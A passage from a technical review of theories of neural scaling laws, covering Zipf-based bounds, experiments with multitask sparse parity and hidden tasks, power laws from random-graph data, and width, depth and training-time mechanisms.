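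Brill also has no mechanism that would push real data toward the threshold, and suggests that people select data near it. Data far below the threshold look random, so there is little point in learning them. Data far above it form one function of so many variables that learning it is hopelessly slow. Learning is both useful and practical only near the threshold. This explanation is plausible for data sets that researchers choose, but it gives no estimate of how close the data should be to the threshold, and the exponent depends on that.

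### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski starts from language instead. His route from Zipf's law to neural scaling passes through two other regularities:

1. **Zipf's law.** The items that follow it can be facts, as in the Santa Fe process, or words.
2. **Heaps' law.** The number of different items in D tokens grows as D^β, where β is short for 1/(1+α).
3. **Hilberg's hypothesis.** The total uncertainty in a text of D tokens is h · D plus a term that grows as D^β, where h is the irreducible loss per token. The second term arises because each new item is partly unpredictable the first time it appears.
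4. **Neural scaling.** After D tokens, the uncertainty of the next token is still above h by an amount proportional to D^(β−1). A model that has read only those D tokens can't do better on average, so α_D is at most 1 − β.

A similar argument about how much information a model can store shows that α_N is at most (1 − β)/β. With β = 1/(1+α), these upper bounds equal the exponents of the quantization model. Dębowski's result is more general because it doesn't depend on how a network learns, but it provides only upper bounds, so a network that learns poorly could have much smaller exponents.

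Estimates of β come from compressing large collections of text, since a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. They give about 0.8 for a variety of languages, which would limit α_D to 0.20 and α_N to 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues measured values of 0.095 and 0.076, well below these limits. But Besiroglu and colleagues fitted values of 0.37 and 0.35, which are above the limits and should be impossible if all the assumptions hold. An α_D of 0.37 would require β to be at most 0.63. The estimate of 0.8 may partly reflect how slowly the compression program learns, since it predicts text much less well than a modern language model.

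Dębowski's chain also depends on Zipf's law, for which linguists have no agreed explanation. It does not identify the sub-tasks either. The new items in a text could be facts about the world or the arbitrary forms of words. A learner has to memorize that a certain animal is called "dog" in English and "Hund" in German, and such conventions could produce the same curve as knowledge about animals.

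### What a power law in the data leaves open

If a power law in the data is enough to produce one in the loss, the scaling curve may reveal very little about what a network has learned. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the data are random numbers from bell-shaped distributions whose variances follow a power law. The data contain no objects, words or rules, and the model's features are also random. The loss still falls as a power law in both parameters and data points, until either outnumbers the underlying directions in the data. Random numbers with equal variances don't produce this behavior, so it comes from the power law in the variances. A network trained on such data would show power-law scaling without learning anything useful.

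The objection is right that a power law in the loss is not evidence that a network is acquiring skills, whether suddenly or gradually. The objection is also compatible with the sub-task explanation, which only claims that skills produce the power law in the case of language.

The spectrum of the data does not determine scaling by itself, because the loss depends on the weights λ_k · c_k², which also reflect the answer the network has to give. If that answer depends on only the first ten directions, the loss falls exponentially, however heavy the tail of the spectrum. Word frequencies don't determine scaling by themselves either. As Dębowski mentions, random typing can produce Zipf's law, because pressing keys and the space bar at random makes short "words" common and long ones rare. Once a model has learned how often the typist presses each key, it has nothing more to learn, even from rare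 words.

Correlations and rules can also describe the same learning. In Cagnetta and Wyart's grammars, a network finds the hidden rules through correlations between tokens. The statistical structure of the data accounts for the exponent, and the network still learns discrete rules.

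## Networks trained on known sub-tasks

Nobody has a complete list of the sub-tasks in ordinary text, so researchers can't directly check whether a language model learns them one at a time. They can instead build a data set, choosing which sub-tasks it contains and how often each occurs, and watch a network learn them. They can then test whether the theory predicts the learning times and exponents from numbers they already know.

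### Five hundred parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues devised the best-known data set of this kind, multitask sparse parity, to test the quantization model. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, made up of control bits and random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines the puzzle. Each puzzle has its own fixed set of relevant task bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

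In a small version with five control bits and ten task bits, one possible input is 01000 1101001100. The second control bit is on, so puzzle 2 applies. If its relevant bits are the second, fifth and seventh task bits, their values are 1, 0 and 1. That makes two ones, so the answer is 0. If the third control bit were on instead, and puzzle 3 used the first, fourth and eighth task bits, the same ten task bits would give three ones and the answer 1. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which bits matter for each puzzle.

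On a parity puzzle, a network that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it flips the answer. Until the network uses all three, its best loss on the puzzle is 0.69 nats, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half.

The main experiment had 500 puzzles, each using three of 100 task bits. The puzzles had Zipf frequencies with α = 0.4, so the most common one made up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer, using Adam and batches of 20,000 examples. To test the effect of network size, they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and supplied fresh examples throughout. To test the effect of the amount of data, they trained a wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million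 examples and recorded its performance when its loss on new examples was lowest.

The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of how frequent the puzzles were, and the average loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. Each puzzle also had a rough threshold in data and in network size, below which networks failed to learn it. The size thresholds were less regular, possibly because a network's random starting weights influence which puzzles it learns.

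Minniti and colleagues measured how much averaging smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 two-bit puzzles, and the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in loss on a typical puzzle. The network tended to learn more frequent puzzles earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a puzzle's frequency and its learning time.

The sub-tasks in these experiments differ only in frequency, but Wang and colleagues used Mano, an artificial family of problems in which longer problems are harder. They fitted S-shaped curves to the losses on single tokens, and the average of these curves closely matched the total loss, both when all lengths were equally common and when the lengths followed a power law.

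### Where the exponents missed

The measured exponents fit the theory less well than the general picture does. For α = 0.4, the quantization model predicts α_S = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They traced part of this gap to learning times. The number of steps needed to bring a puzzle's loss below 0.1 bits, their threshold for counting it as learned, was proportional to frequency^(−0.81) instead of frequency^(−1). A puzzle 1,000 times rarer than another therefore took about 270 times as long to learn.

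The optimizer probably explains these shorter learning times, since Adam speeds up rare skills in the Geometry model of Liu and colleagues.

Faster learning of rare puzzles raises the predicted α_S only to 0.35, which doesn't close the gap. The list's finite length also matters because it bends the curve downward early, as in the six-class ladder. Between one and 100 learned puzzles, the remaining loss falls with an average exponent of 0.50 in the number learned, compared with 0.40 for an endless list. The table combines the two corrections.

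| Learning time proportional to | Length of list | α_S |
|---|---|---|
| frequency^(−1) | endless | 0.29 |
| frequency^(−0.81) | endless | 0.35 |
| frequency^(−1) | 500 | 0.36 |
| frequency^(−0.81) | 500 | 0.44 |
| Measured | 500 | 0.45 |

The close match in the last two rows is partly luck, because the average slope depends on the chosen range of 1 to 100 puzzles. But any short list makes the exponent larger, and this affects other toy experiments too. Liu and colleagues simulated their Geometry model with 1,000 skills whose frequencies were proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0. For that case, the quantization model predicts a parameter exponent of zero, but the simulation gave about 0.34, the same as for the Chinchilla models. With only 1,000 skills, however, learning the most common ones first gives an exponent of about 0.37 between 10 and 250 skills. The agreement with Chinchilla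 may therefore come from the length of the list.

The other two exponents did not match their predicted values either. The data exponent α_D was well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect that this happened because they measured each network at its lowest test loss, when it had not yet learned some of the rarer puzzles. When they also counted puzzles learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(1+α)), as the theory predicts.

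The parameter exponent α_N was below α for small α and above it for large α. A short list can't explain the low values, since it should raise the exponent, most strongly when α is small. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size affects both how many puzzles fit and how well training works. α_N also depends on the optimizer. It was consistently lower when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data with a different setting of Adam.

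### Why a skill arrives late and then quickly

In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, each skill is a product R of two parameters, with a target of 1. If the two start out equal, R grows in each step by

2η · p_k · R · (1 − R),

where η is the learning rate and p_k the frequency of the skill. At first R is tiny, so the growth is tiny too. As R increases, it speeds up its own growth, until the factor 1 − R approaches zero and growth stops. This produces the S-shaped curve given earlier.

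*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a model that has only one parameter per skill. Its growth per step is η · p_k · (1 − R), without the factor R, so every skill starts improving immediately. Suppose one skill is ten times as common as another. When the common skill reaches 90 percent of its target, the rare one has reached 21 percent in the one-parameter model, but only 0.25 percent in the two-parameter model with a starting product of 0.001. Two layers are therefore enough to make a model learn common and rare skills in separate stages.

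The separation is weaker between skills of similar frequency. If the second skill is half as common as the first, it has reached 9 percent with two parameters and 68 percent with one. Neighboring skills far down a Zipf list have similar frequencies, so a network should learn them in overlapping groups.

The separate stages may also explain why a model with built-in skills can describe a network that has to discover them. If a network mostly finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next, the skills barely interfere with each other, and each behaves as though it had its own parameters.

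### Predicting four skills from one

Nam and colleagues tested their model against a network trained on five three-bit puzzles, with 32 task bits and α = 0.6, which makes the fifth puzzle 13 times rarer than the first. They first trained a network on a single puzzle to measure how much more slowly a real network learns than their model, how much more data it needs and how much larger it has to be. They then used these three measurements to predict when a network would learn each of the five puzzles.

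| Resource | Fitted on one puzzle | Prediction for five puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 22 times slower than with a built-in skill | the same curve, slowed in proportion to 1/p_k |
| Samples | 800 examples of the puzzle | 800/p_k in total: about 1,350 for the first, 17,700 for the fifth |
| Hidden neurons | 4 | 4k neurons for the first k puzzles |

The networks learned the puzzles in the predicted order and at close to the predicted steps, sample sizes and widths. This is a stronger test than fitting a power law to the average loss, because it checks the predicted timing for each puzzle. The results for samples and neurons also support the quantization model's assumptions that each quantum requires a fixed minimum number of examples and a fixed amount of network capacity. However, the puzzles were all of the same kind and difficulty, so there was little reason for either quantity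 to vary.

Real networks began to learn each puzzle at about the time the model predicted but took longer to finish, because several neurons share the work and some learn slowly. With too few examples, they did worse than predicted. If a network has seen half of the 800 examples, the formula predicts 1 − √0.5, or 29 percent of the target, but actual networks stayed lower and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the common puzzles. The results for width varied a lot between runs, because some networks used neurons for a rare puzzle before they had learned a more common one.

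They also trained a transformer on five puzzles with α = 0.9. It first showed progress on the k-th puzzle after a time proportional to k^(1+α), and therefore to 1/p_k, as the model predicts.

### Sub-tasks that improve gradually

Parity puzzles are unusual because a network has to solve them almost completely before its loss falls at all. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose squaring a number, a sub-task that allows any degree of success. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and penalized its weights, which drove the weights of unneeded neurons to zero. They varied the number of neurons that remained in use by changing how much the error counted relative to the penalty. The error was inversely proportional to this number, so doubling the neurons roughly halved the error.

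They then trained the network to square two numbers and gave one of the errors more weight. As the number of neurons in use grew, both sub-tasks gained neurons, and the ratio between them stayed constant. This makes sense if the loss is a/n_1 + b/n_2, where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of neurons used for each sub-task. For a fixed total n_1 + n_2, the loss is lowest when n_1/n_2 = √(a/b), so a sub-task with four times the weight gets twice as many neurons at every size. All sub-tasks then improve together, and the total loss is also inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

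To compare this with language models, Song and colleagues assumed that the number of neurons serving each sub-task grows in proportion to the network's width, and that developers increase depth and width by the same factor. The number of parameters then grows as the cube of the width, which gives α_N = 1/3. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 for Chinchilla, but Song and colleagues warn that the agreement could be pure coincidence.

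This caution is justified because the predicted exponent is the same for all data, whereas the parameter exponent on multitask sparse parity changed with α even though the network design stayed the same. It is also unclear why the error should be inversely proportional to the number of neurons. One possible explanation was that a network averages many independent attempts at the same answer, but Song and colleagues found that the errors of these attempts were strongly correlated, so averaging them would bring little benefit.

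The experiments also involved only a few sub-tasks, and a long list changes the result. Suppose that the sub-tasks have Zipf frequencies and that each improves in inverse proportion to its neurons. The best division then gives sub-task k a share proportional to the square root of its frequency, or k^(−(1+α)/2). If α is below 1, the sum of these shares grows without limit as the list gets longer. Sub-tasks far down the list would get less than one neuron each, so the network has to leave them out. A network with n neurons can serve a number of sub-tasks proportional to n, and the loss from the ones it leaves out falls as n^(−α). The loss that remains on the others,

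(√p_1 + √p_2 + … + √p_n)² / n,

also falls as n^(−α). Gradual improvement therefore gives the same exponent in n as the quantization model whenever α is below 1. Only for α above 1 is the sum of the shares finite, and then the total loss falls as 1/n. The scaling curve of a large network can't show whether its sub-tasks are all-or-nothing or improve by degrees.

### Why small networks miss rare tasks

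The quantization model attributes the advantage of larger networks to their greater capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ask why a small network wouldn't eventually catch up if it had unlimited data. The fitted scaling laws imply that it wouldn't. According to the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 100 million parameters can't reach a loss below 2.613 nats however much data it trains on, while one with a billion parameters gets below that level after about 11 billion tokens. The smaller model must therefore be unable to learn part of what the larger one learns under the same kind of training.

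Huang and colleagues looked for that part in a mixture of 32 artificial tasks with different frequencies. Each task depends on its own list of features (directions in the input), ordered from strong to weak. The network compresses the input to N numbers shared by all the tasks, then computes each task's answer from them. Its loss on a task is the total strength of the features it has left out.

The utility of keeping a feature is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. For example, suppose one task makes up 95 percent of the data and another makes up 5 percent, and the j-th feature of each has strength 1/j². The utilities of the common task's features begin with 0.950, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.050, so it ranks fifth,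 and a network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. The network learns this feature at width 5, but it needs width 10 to learn the rare task's second feature.

Trained networks followed this rule. The loss on each task matched the calculation, and networks that were too narrow for the rare tasks didn't improve when training lasted ten times as long. These networks could have learned any one of the 32 tasks on its own, but training allocated their width to the common tasks because this lowered the average loss more.

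The ordering combines ideas from the quantization model and the spectral account. Frequency matters as it does for quanta, but the units of learning are features, and a task can be partly learned. The network may still be improving on a common task with many weak features when it starts to learn a rare task.

### Learning and forgetting

A network trains on a rare task only occasionally, and on other tasks in between. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of the updates from common tasks is limited by how much of those tasks remains unlearned. In a wide network, that remainder soon becomes small, and later updates barely affect what the network has learned about rare tasks. A narrow network always has more features of the common tasks left to learn, so updates from those tasks keep displacing the rare features. A rare feature can remain only if its utility exceeds that of the least useful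 common feature in the network.

They tested this by withholding the rarest task for a number of steps, such as 1,280, and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept part of it and built on it. Longer gaps reduced final performance at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

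This is a problem for the simplest version of the quantization model, in which a network learns a quantum once it has seen enough examples, regardless of when they come. In a small network, the same number of examples can be enough if they arrive evenly and too few if they arrive in bursts. Crowding had a different effect in Liu and colleagues' Geometry model. When there were more skills than independent directions for them, the network never learned some skills, and it became worse than random guessing on others because learning stronger skills moved it in the wrong direction.

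### Known sub-tasks hidden in real text

These experiments show that the proposed mechanism is possible, but much of the result follows from how the researchers built the data. They chose Zipf frequencies, and in the parity experiments they also chose puzzles that produce sudden drops and added control bits that mark which puzzle applies. Nothing in a newspaper article marks which skill the next word requires. The puzzles are also unrelated to each other, which Michaud and colleagues later named as one of the data set's main limitations. The results on multitask sparse parity would be the same even if language contained no quanta.

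Huang and colleagues hid known tasks in ordinary training text. They gave 100 random tokens a secret order. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and has to predict a third that depends on which of the two comes first in that order. The second task is modular addition, in which tokens stand for numbers that add up like hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing. They mixed the training examples into the text at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches, and trained language models with the OLMo architecture and 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens.

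Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. They also gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the order of the tokens and not just memorized examples. In the clock task, only the larger models did this, and only when the examples were fairly frequent. The comparison task also fell where expected, given its frequency, among similar tasks already in the training text.

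The models also resembled the small artificial networks internally. Huang and colleagues located the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They then compared the direction in which training on the rest of the text pushed those neurons with the direction that matters for the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction) and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero. Training on the rest of the text therefore disturbed what the small model had learned about the task much more than it disturbed the large one.

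This experiment is better evidence about language models than any parity puzzle, because the other sub-tasks in the text were real. But the two hidden tasks make up a tiny part of the training data, and how a model learns them doesn't show how the rest of the loss is divided among sub-tasks. Huang and colleagues also varied only frequency, because they had no good measure of a natural task's complexity.

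*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes similar thresholds for facts. Models trained on invented biographies mixed with other text abruptly started to learn the biographies as either model size or the share of biographies increased. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact followed a power law in model size, both for these biographies and for knowledge taken from Wikipedia. The quantization model predicts such a relation, with the lowest frequency proportional to N^(−(1+α)). A network with ten times the parameters should therefore learn facts that are more than ten times rarer, or about 25 times rarer for α = 0.4.

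## Power laws from data that contain none

Michaud and colleagues made the frequencies of their parity puzzles follow Zipf's law, a power law, and found power laws in the loss. That result supports the sub-task explanation only if the loss would have behaved differently without those frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on data that contain no power law, and the loss still fell as a power law.

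### Random walks on a random graph

The data come from random walks on an Erdős–Rényi graph, a network in which every pair of points, or nodes, has the same small chance of a link. This one has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, so a typical node has about 13 neighbors. A random walk starts at some node and repeatedly moves to a neighbor, choosing each with equal probability. The list of visited nodes serves as the text, with one token per node, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict the next node. Only the current node matters for this prediction, so the task amounts to filling in a large table of next-node probabilities.

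A walker can cross each link in either direction, which makes 106,584 possible steps, all equally common over a long walk. If each step counts as a sub-task, the sub-tasks are equally frequent, and there is no obvious reason for some to be harder than others. When items are equally frequent, the loss of Hutter's memorizing learner falls exponentially.

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss against network size N, for several fixed amounts of data, and to the loss against the amount of data D, for several fixed network sizes. The average exponents were α_N = 1.03 and α_D = 0.75. The power law fitted better than an exponential. The researchers state that the average squared errors of the two fits differ by a factor of 50 to 100 across their experiments as a whole, but for loss against data the factor is 24 on the graph and 15 on real text.

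Making the data less uniform changed little. Weighting the links so that some steps became much more likely than others, but without introducing a power law, gave exponents of 0.93 and 0.74. A graph in which the number of links per node did follow a power law gave similar results, with a slightly worse power-law fit for parameters.

A simple counting argument explains part of this. A program could predict the walk by counting how often each step has occurred, and its excess loss would fall as 1/D, like the estimation term in Hutter's model, even though the data have no heavy tail. The transformer's loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75. Nobody has derived this exponent or the exponent of 1.03 for parameters.

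Barkeshli and colleagues measured only the total loss, so a defender of the sub-task explanation could reply that the transformer may have learned the steps at widely different times even though they were all alike. But the spread of learning times would then come from the training process, not from the frequency or difficulty of sub-tasks in the data.

### From the graph to real text

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language in stages. They started with a bigram model, which picks each token using only the token before it, with probabilities based on counts from real text, so its output is a random walk on a graph of 50,257 tokens. Next, they trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on web text and used their output as training data. Finally, they used the web text itself. The estimated irreducible loss fell from 5.40 nats for bigrams to 3.18 for real text, because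 the wider context rules out more continuations.

| Training data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Language bigrams | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data exponent drops from the graph to the bigrams, while the parameter exponent barely changes. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so this is roughly what one would expect if rare items slow down learning from data. But the two datasets also differ in size, which affects the exponents by itself. The bigram graph has hundreds of times more links, and a random graph with 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. To save computation, Barkeshli and colleagues also deleted every token pair that occurred five times or fewer, which removed about three quarters of the distinct pairs and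 much of the rare tail.

The parameter exponent nearly halves from the bigrams to the one-layer text. Word frequencies are very unlikely to be the reason, since the one-layer transformer learned from the same kind of text. The main difference is that predictions for the one-layer text depend on more than one earlier token. Sub-tasks that involve context could be responsible, but the exponents alone don't show this.

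Power laws therefore do not require heavy-tailed sub-tasks. Such sub-tasks may still matter in language, because the exponents are much smaller for real text than for the graph. Cutting the loss gap to a tenth takes about 9 times the parameters or 22 times the data on the graph, but 100 times the parameters or 275 times the data on real text. If a loss is a sum of power laws, the one with the smallest exponent eventually makes up nearly all of it, so a component that fell as steeply as the loss on the graph would soon be negligible in language. Something slower must account for most of the remaining gap, and a heavy tail of sub-tasks is one candidate.

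The exponents also depend on how the networks are trained. All the values in the table come from networks trained with maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network. With the standard rule, longer sequences and larger batches, the exponents for real text were α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.51. The results on random graphs required a careful search for good learning rates. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect training at every size might remove the power law in N, because small networks often fail to learn things they are large enough to represent.

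### Crowded directions and the width of a network

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and several co-workers have proposed other explanations for the slow decline in language models' loss. Each concerns one quantity (network width, network depth or training length), and none requires a power law in the data.

A transformer represents each token between its layers with m numbers, where m is the model's width. A model with a width of a few thousand has to distinguish over 50,000 tokens and probably far more concepts. It can do this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then tries to restore the list. Each feature is absent from most examples, and some features are more common than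 others.

If superposition is weak, the network gives perpendicular directions to the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features. For Zipf frequencies, the loss scales as m^(−α), which is the quantization model's parameter law with features in place of quanta. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

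If superposition is strong, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference. A short calculation gives the exponent:

1. Suppose that only feature j is present, with strength 1. The network represents it by a direction of length 1.
2. To restore feature i, the network measures how far this representation points along the direction of feature i. The answer should be zero, so any overlap between the two directions is an error, and the squared error is the overlap squared.
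3. Choose the coordinates so that the first axis points along the direction of feature j. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the direction of feature i.
4. The squares of the m coordinates of any direction of length 1 add up to 1. If directions are random, no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/m on average.

The expected squared error is therefore 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. The calculation doesn't involve feature frequencies. The network's readout also includes a threshold that suppresses some of the interference, but this doesn't change the exponent. Choosing the directions carefully doesn't help much either, because among 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of 0.031 or more, which is close to 1/√1,000, or 0.032.

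Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition by penalizing long feature vectors or by pushing their lengths toward 1. They tried feature frequencies that declined linearly, exponentially or as a power law. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the width m in all three cases. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. For Zipf frequencies with α = 0.2, making the model ten times wider should reduce the loss to 63 percent of its original value under weak superposition and to 10 percent under strong superposition.

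Strong superposition doesn't completely remove the influence of the data. Only about m²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular, and the features beyond that number interfere more. In the experiments, the width exponent was about 1 or 2α, whichever was larger, so it depended on the data once α exceeded 0.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule and gave a rough argument for it, but did not derive it.

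In four families of language models, the output vectors of different tokens had average squared overlaps close to 1/m, about as predicted. But we don't know whether the representations of facts and skills overlap in the same way.

In this account, a wider network separates the features it already has instead of adding new ones, so each increase in width should slightly lower the loss on many predictions. In the quantization model, an increase in width should improve a few predictions a lot and leave most of them unchanged.

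### Similar layers and the depth of a network

A network's depth ℓ is its number of layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network might use additional layers. The layers might build more abstract features from simpler ones, as in the grammars of Cagnetta and Wyart. They might follow a smooth path from input to output in smaller steps. Or they might each estimate roughly the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

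The last possibility gives a simple scaling law. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If ℓ layers share a correction equally, each contributes 1/ℓ of it, with an error proportional to 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum of ℓ of them is only about √ℓ times as large as one. The total error is therefore proportional to √ℓ/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error when predictions are close to the best possible, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

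Smooth paths lead to a different exponent. Taking smaller steps reduces the error of each step to about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, the total error is about ℓ^(−3/2) and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

To see which case applies, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the representation of a token. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers all made similar, much smaller turns. This held for 99.6 percent of tokens, and most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. The turns were proportionally smaller in deeper models, so these models did not seem to add a new level of abstraction with each layer. The directions of successive changes were also nearly unrelated, which is evidence against a smooth path.

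They then trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with 128 layers. When all the teacher's layers were the same, which makes its path smooth, the students' depth exponent rose from 1 to about 3 during training. When the teacher's layers were independent, the exponent stayed close to 1, and the students' layers behaved like those of the language models. An exponent near 1 isn't conclusive by itself, because students of the smooth teacher also had one when the teacher's outputs were so sharp that training hadn't finished.

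Averaging errors across layers is compatible with sub-tasks, because different groups of layers could still have learned separate functions. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, one group of layers in a Pythia model retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle". Liu and colleagues suggest that extra layers enlarge such groups, so that errors average out within each group. Extra depth would then make the network better at functions it already has, whereas in the quantization model extra parameters make room for new ones.

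In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked to attention to explain why many layers would do the same thing. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to use. It scores every earlier token and normally converts the scores into weights with softmax, a nonlinear function that can put nearly all the weight on one token. Linear attention uses the scores directly, so irrelevant tokens always contribute something.

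Peng and colleagues gave linear-attention and softmax-attention networks a list of labeled inputs and asked them to label a new one. In the easy version, the network had to find the matching input and copy its label. Linear attention solved this gradually, needing few layers for strong directions in the data and many for weak ones. Its loss fell as a power law in depth, with an exponent that depended on the spectrum of the data. Softmax attention solved the task in one layer.

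In the harder version, the correct answer is the average of the labels of the two most similar inputs. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above a constant floor fell as 1/ℓ for every spectrum tested, including a flat one, and strong and weak directions improved together. The order of learning in the spectral account therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

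The 1/ℓ law follows partly from how Peng and colleagues simplified the network. They kept the representation of the context fixed, so the output is exactly the average of ℓ separate predictions. The loss is then the error that all layers share plus a term proportional to 1/ℓ for the errors that differ between layers. The experiments were still informative because they showed that the layers kept differing by about the same amount as the network got deeper. When they let the context change from layer to layer, they saw signs of the same law, but they have no theory for that case and tested only artificial tasks.

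### Sharp predictions and the length of training

Language models also use softmax to produce their predictions. The last layer gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Confident predictions therefore require large differences between logits. With only two candidate tokens, a difference of 2 gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3 and 0.7 percent.

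Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that learning such differences can produce a power law by itself. Their argument is easiest to follow with only two competing tokens:

1. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly in every context, but its logits are too small. A single number β sets their scale, and training has to increase it.
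2. Let β · g be the difference between the two logits in a given context. If the correct prediction is almost certain, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−βg)). This is close to zero when βg is well above 1, but can be as high as 0.69 nats when βg is small.
3. The remaining loss therefore comes mostly from contexts in which g is smaller than about 1/β. If the values of g are spread evenly near zero, the share of such contexts is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss.
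4. The slope of a loss proportional to 1/β is proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent increases β at this rate, so β³ grows in proportion to training time t. The scale β therefore grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to S if the learning rate is constant. Halving the gap takes 8 times as much training. The quantization model also gives an exponent of 1/3 when α = 0.5, so measuring that exponent can't distinguish between the two explanations.

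The derivation's two main conditions are that the distributions to be learned are sharply peaked and that, in some contexts, the most likely next words are nearly tied. Liu and colleagues give the example "my favorite pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" may be about equally likely. If the distributions are flat, the loss falls exponentially rather than as a power law. The power law also ends when β gets close to its target.

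In one sense, this mechanism is also a mixture of easy and hard cases. A context with a small g is hard, and the network takes time proportional to 1/g³ to predict it well. Softmax turns an ordinary spread of g into a heavy tail of learning times. But these contexts aren't separate sub-tasks, because they all improve as the same number β grows. Their losses also fall slowly. In the two-token case, going from 90 to 10 percent of the initial loss takes an 18-fold increase in β, which requires about 6,000 times as much training. A skill in the model of Nam and colleagues needs less than twice as much training for the same drop.

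Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer network that learned to match 128 output probabilities. As they made the target distributions sharper, the loss curve changed from roughly exponential to a power law with an exponent of about 1/3. The exponent stayed the same when they used data with power-law structure, added layers, or trained a network to classify handwritten digits.

It is less clear whether a language model's output meets the conditions. Liu and colleagues estimated that next-token distributions are as sharp as those from random logits with β of at least 6.87, while the power law begins at around 4.55. If the true value were close to 6.87, β could grow only by a factor of 1.5 after the power law begins. That growth takes about 3.4 times as much training, which is far too short a range for a scaling law. Real logits aren't random, so the estimate is rough, but output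 probabilities alone may not be sharp enough.

### Attention as the slow part

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law As Attention Tries To Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) later studied the same bottleneck in attention instead of the output. They built a small network with one softmax in the middle and another at the output, and varied how sharp a distribution each had to learn. The loss eventually fell as t^(−1/3) if either softmax had to learn sharp distributions, but could fall much faster if neither did. They also proved that the 1/β law holds for almost any reasonable measure of error, which explains why a softmax in the middle of a network can have the same effect as one at the end.

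Many attention heads in the later layers of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model concentrate on very few tokens. Late in training, the logits of some heads kept growing roughly as the cube root of training time, while those of the output layer didn't.

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy the logits of an already trained model. They measured the error directly on the logits, so the output softmax played no part. The scale of the output logits soon stopped growing, as expected, but some attention heads continued to sharpen. The late part of the loss curve again had an exponent of about 1/3, so the output softmax can't be the only cause.

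The theory assumes a network that already points in the right direction and only has to become more confident. An attention head, for example, already gives the highest score to the right token. Learning which token to attend to is a separate problem, and a language model may still be learning this for rare patterns while its attention on common ones sharpens. A sub-task could therefore appear suddenly and then improve slowly for the rest of training.

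### Fixed exponents and changing constants

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three mechanisms into one formula:

L = c_t / t^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L∞.

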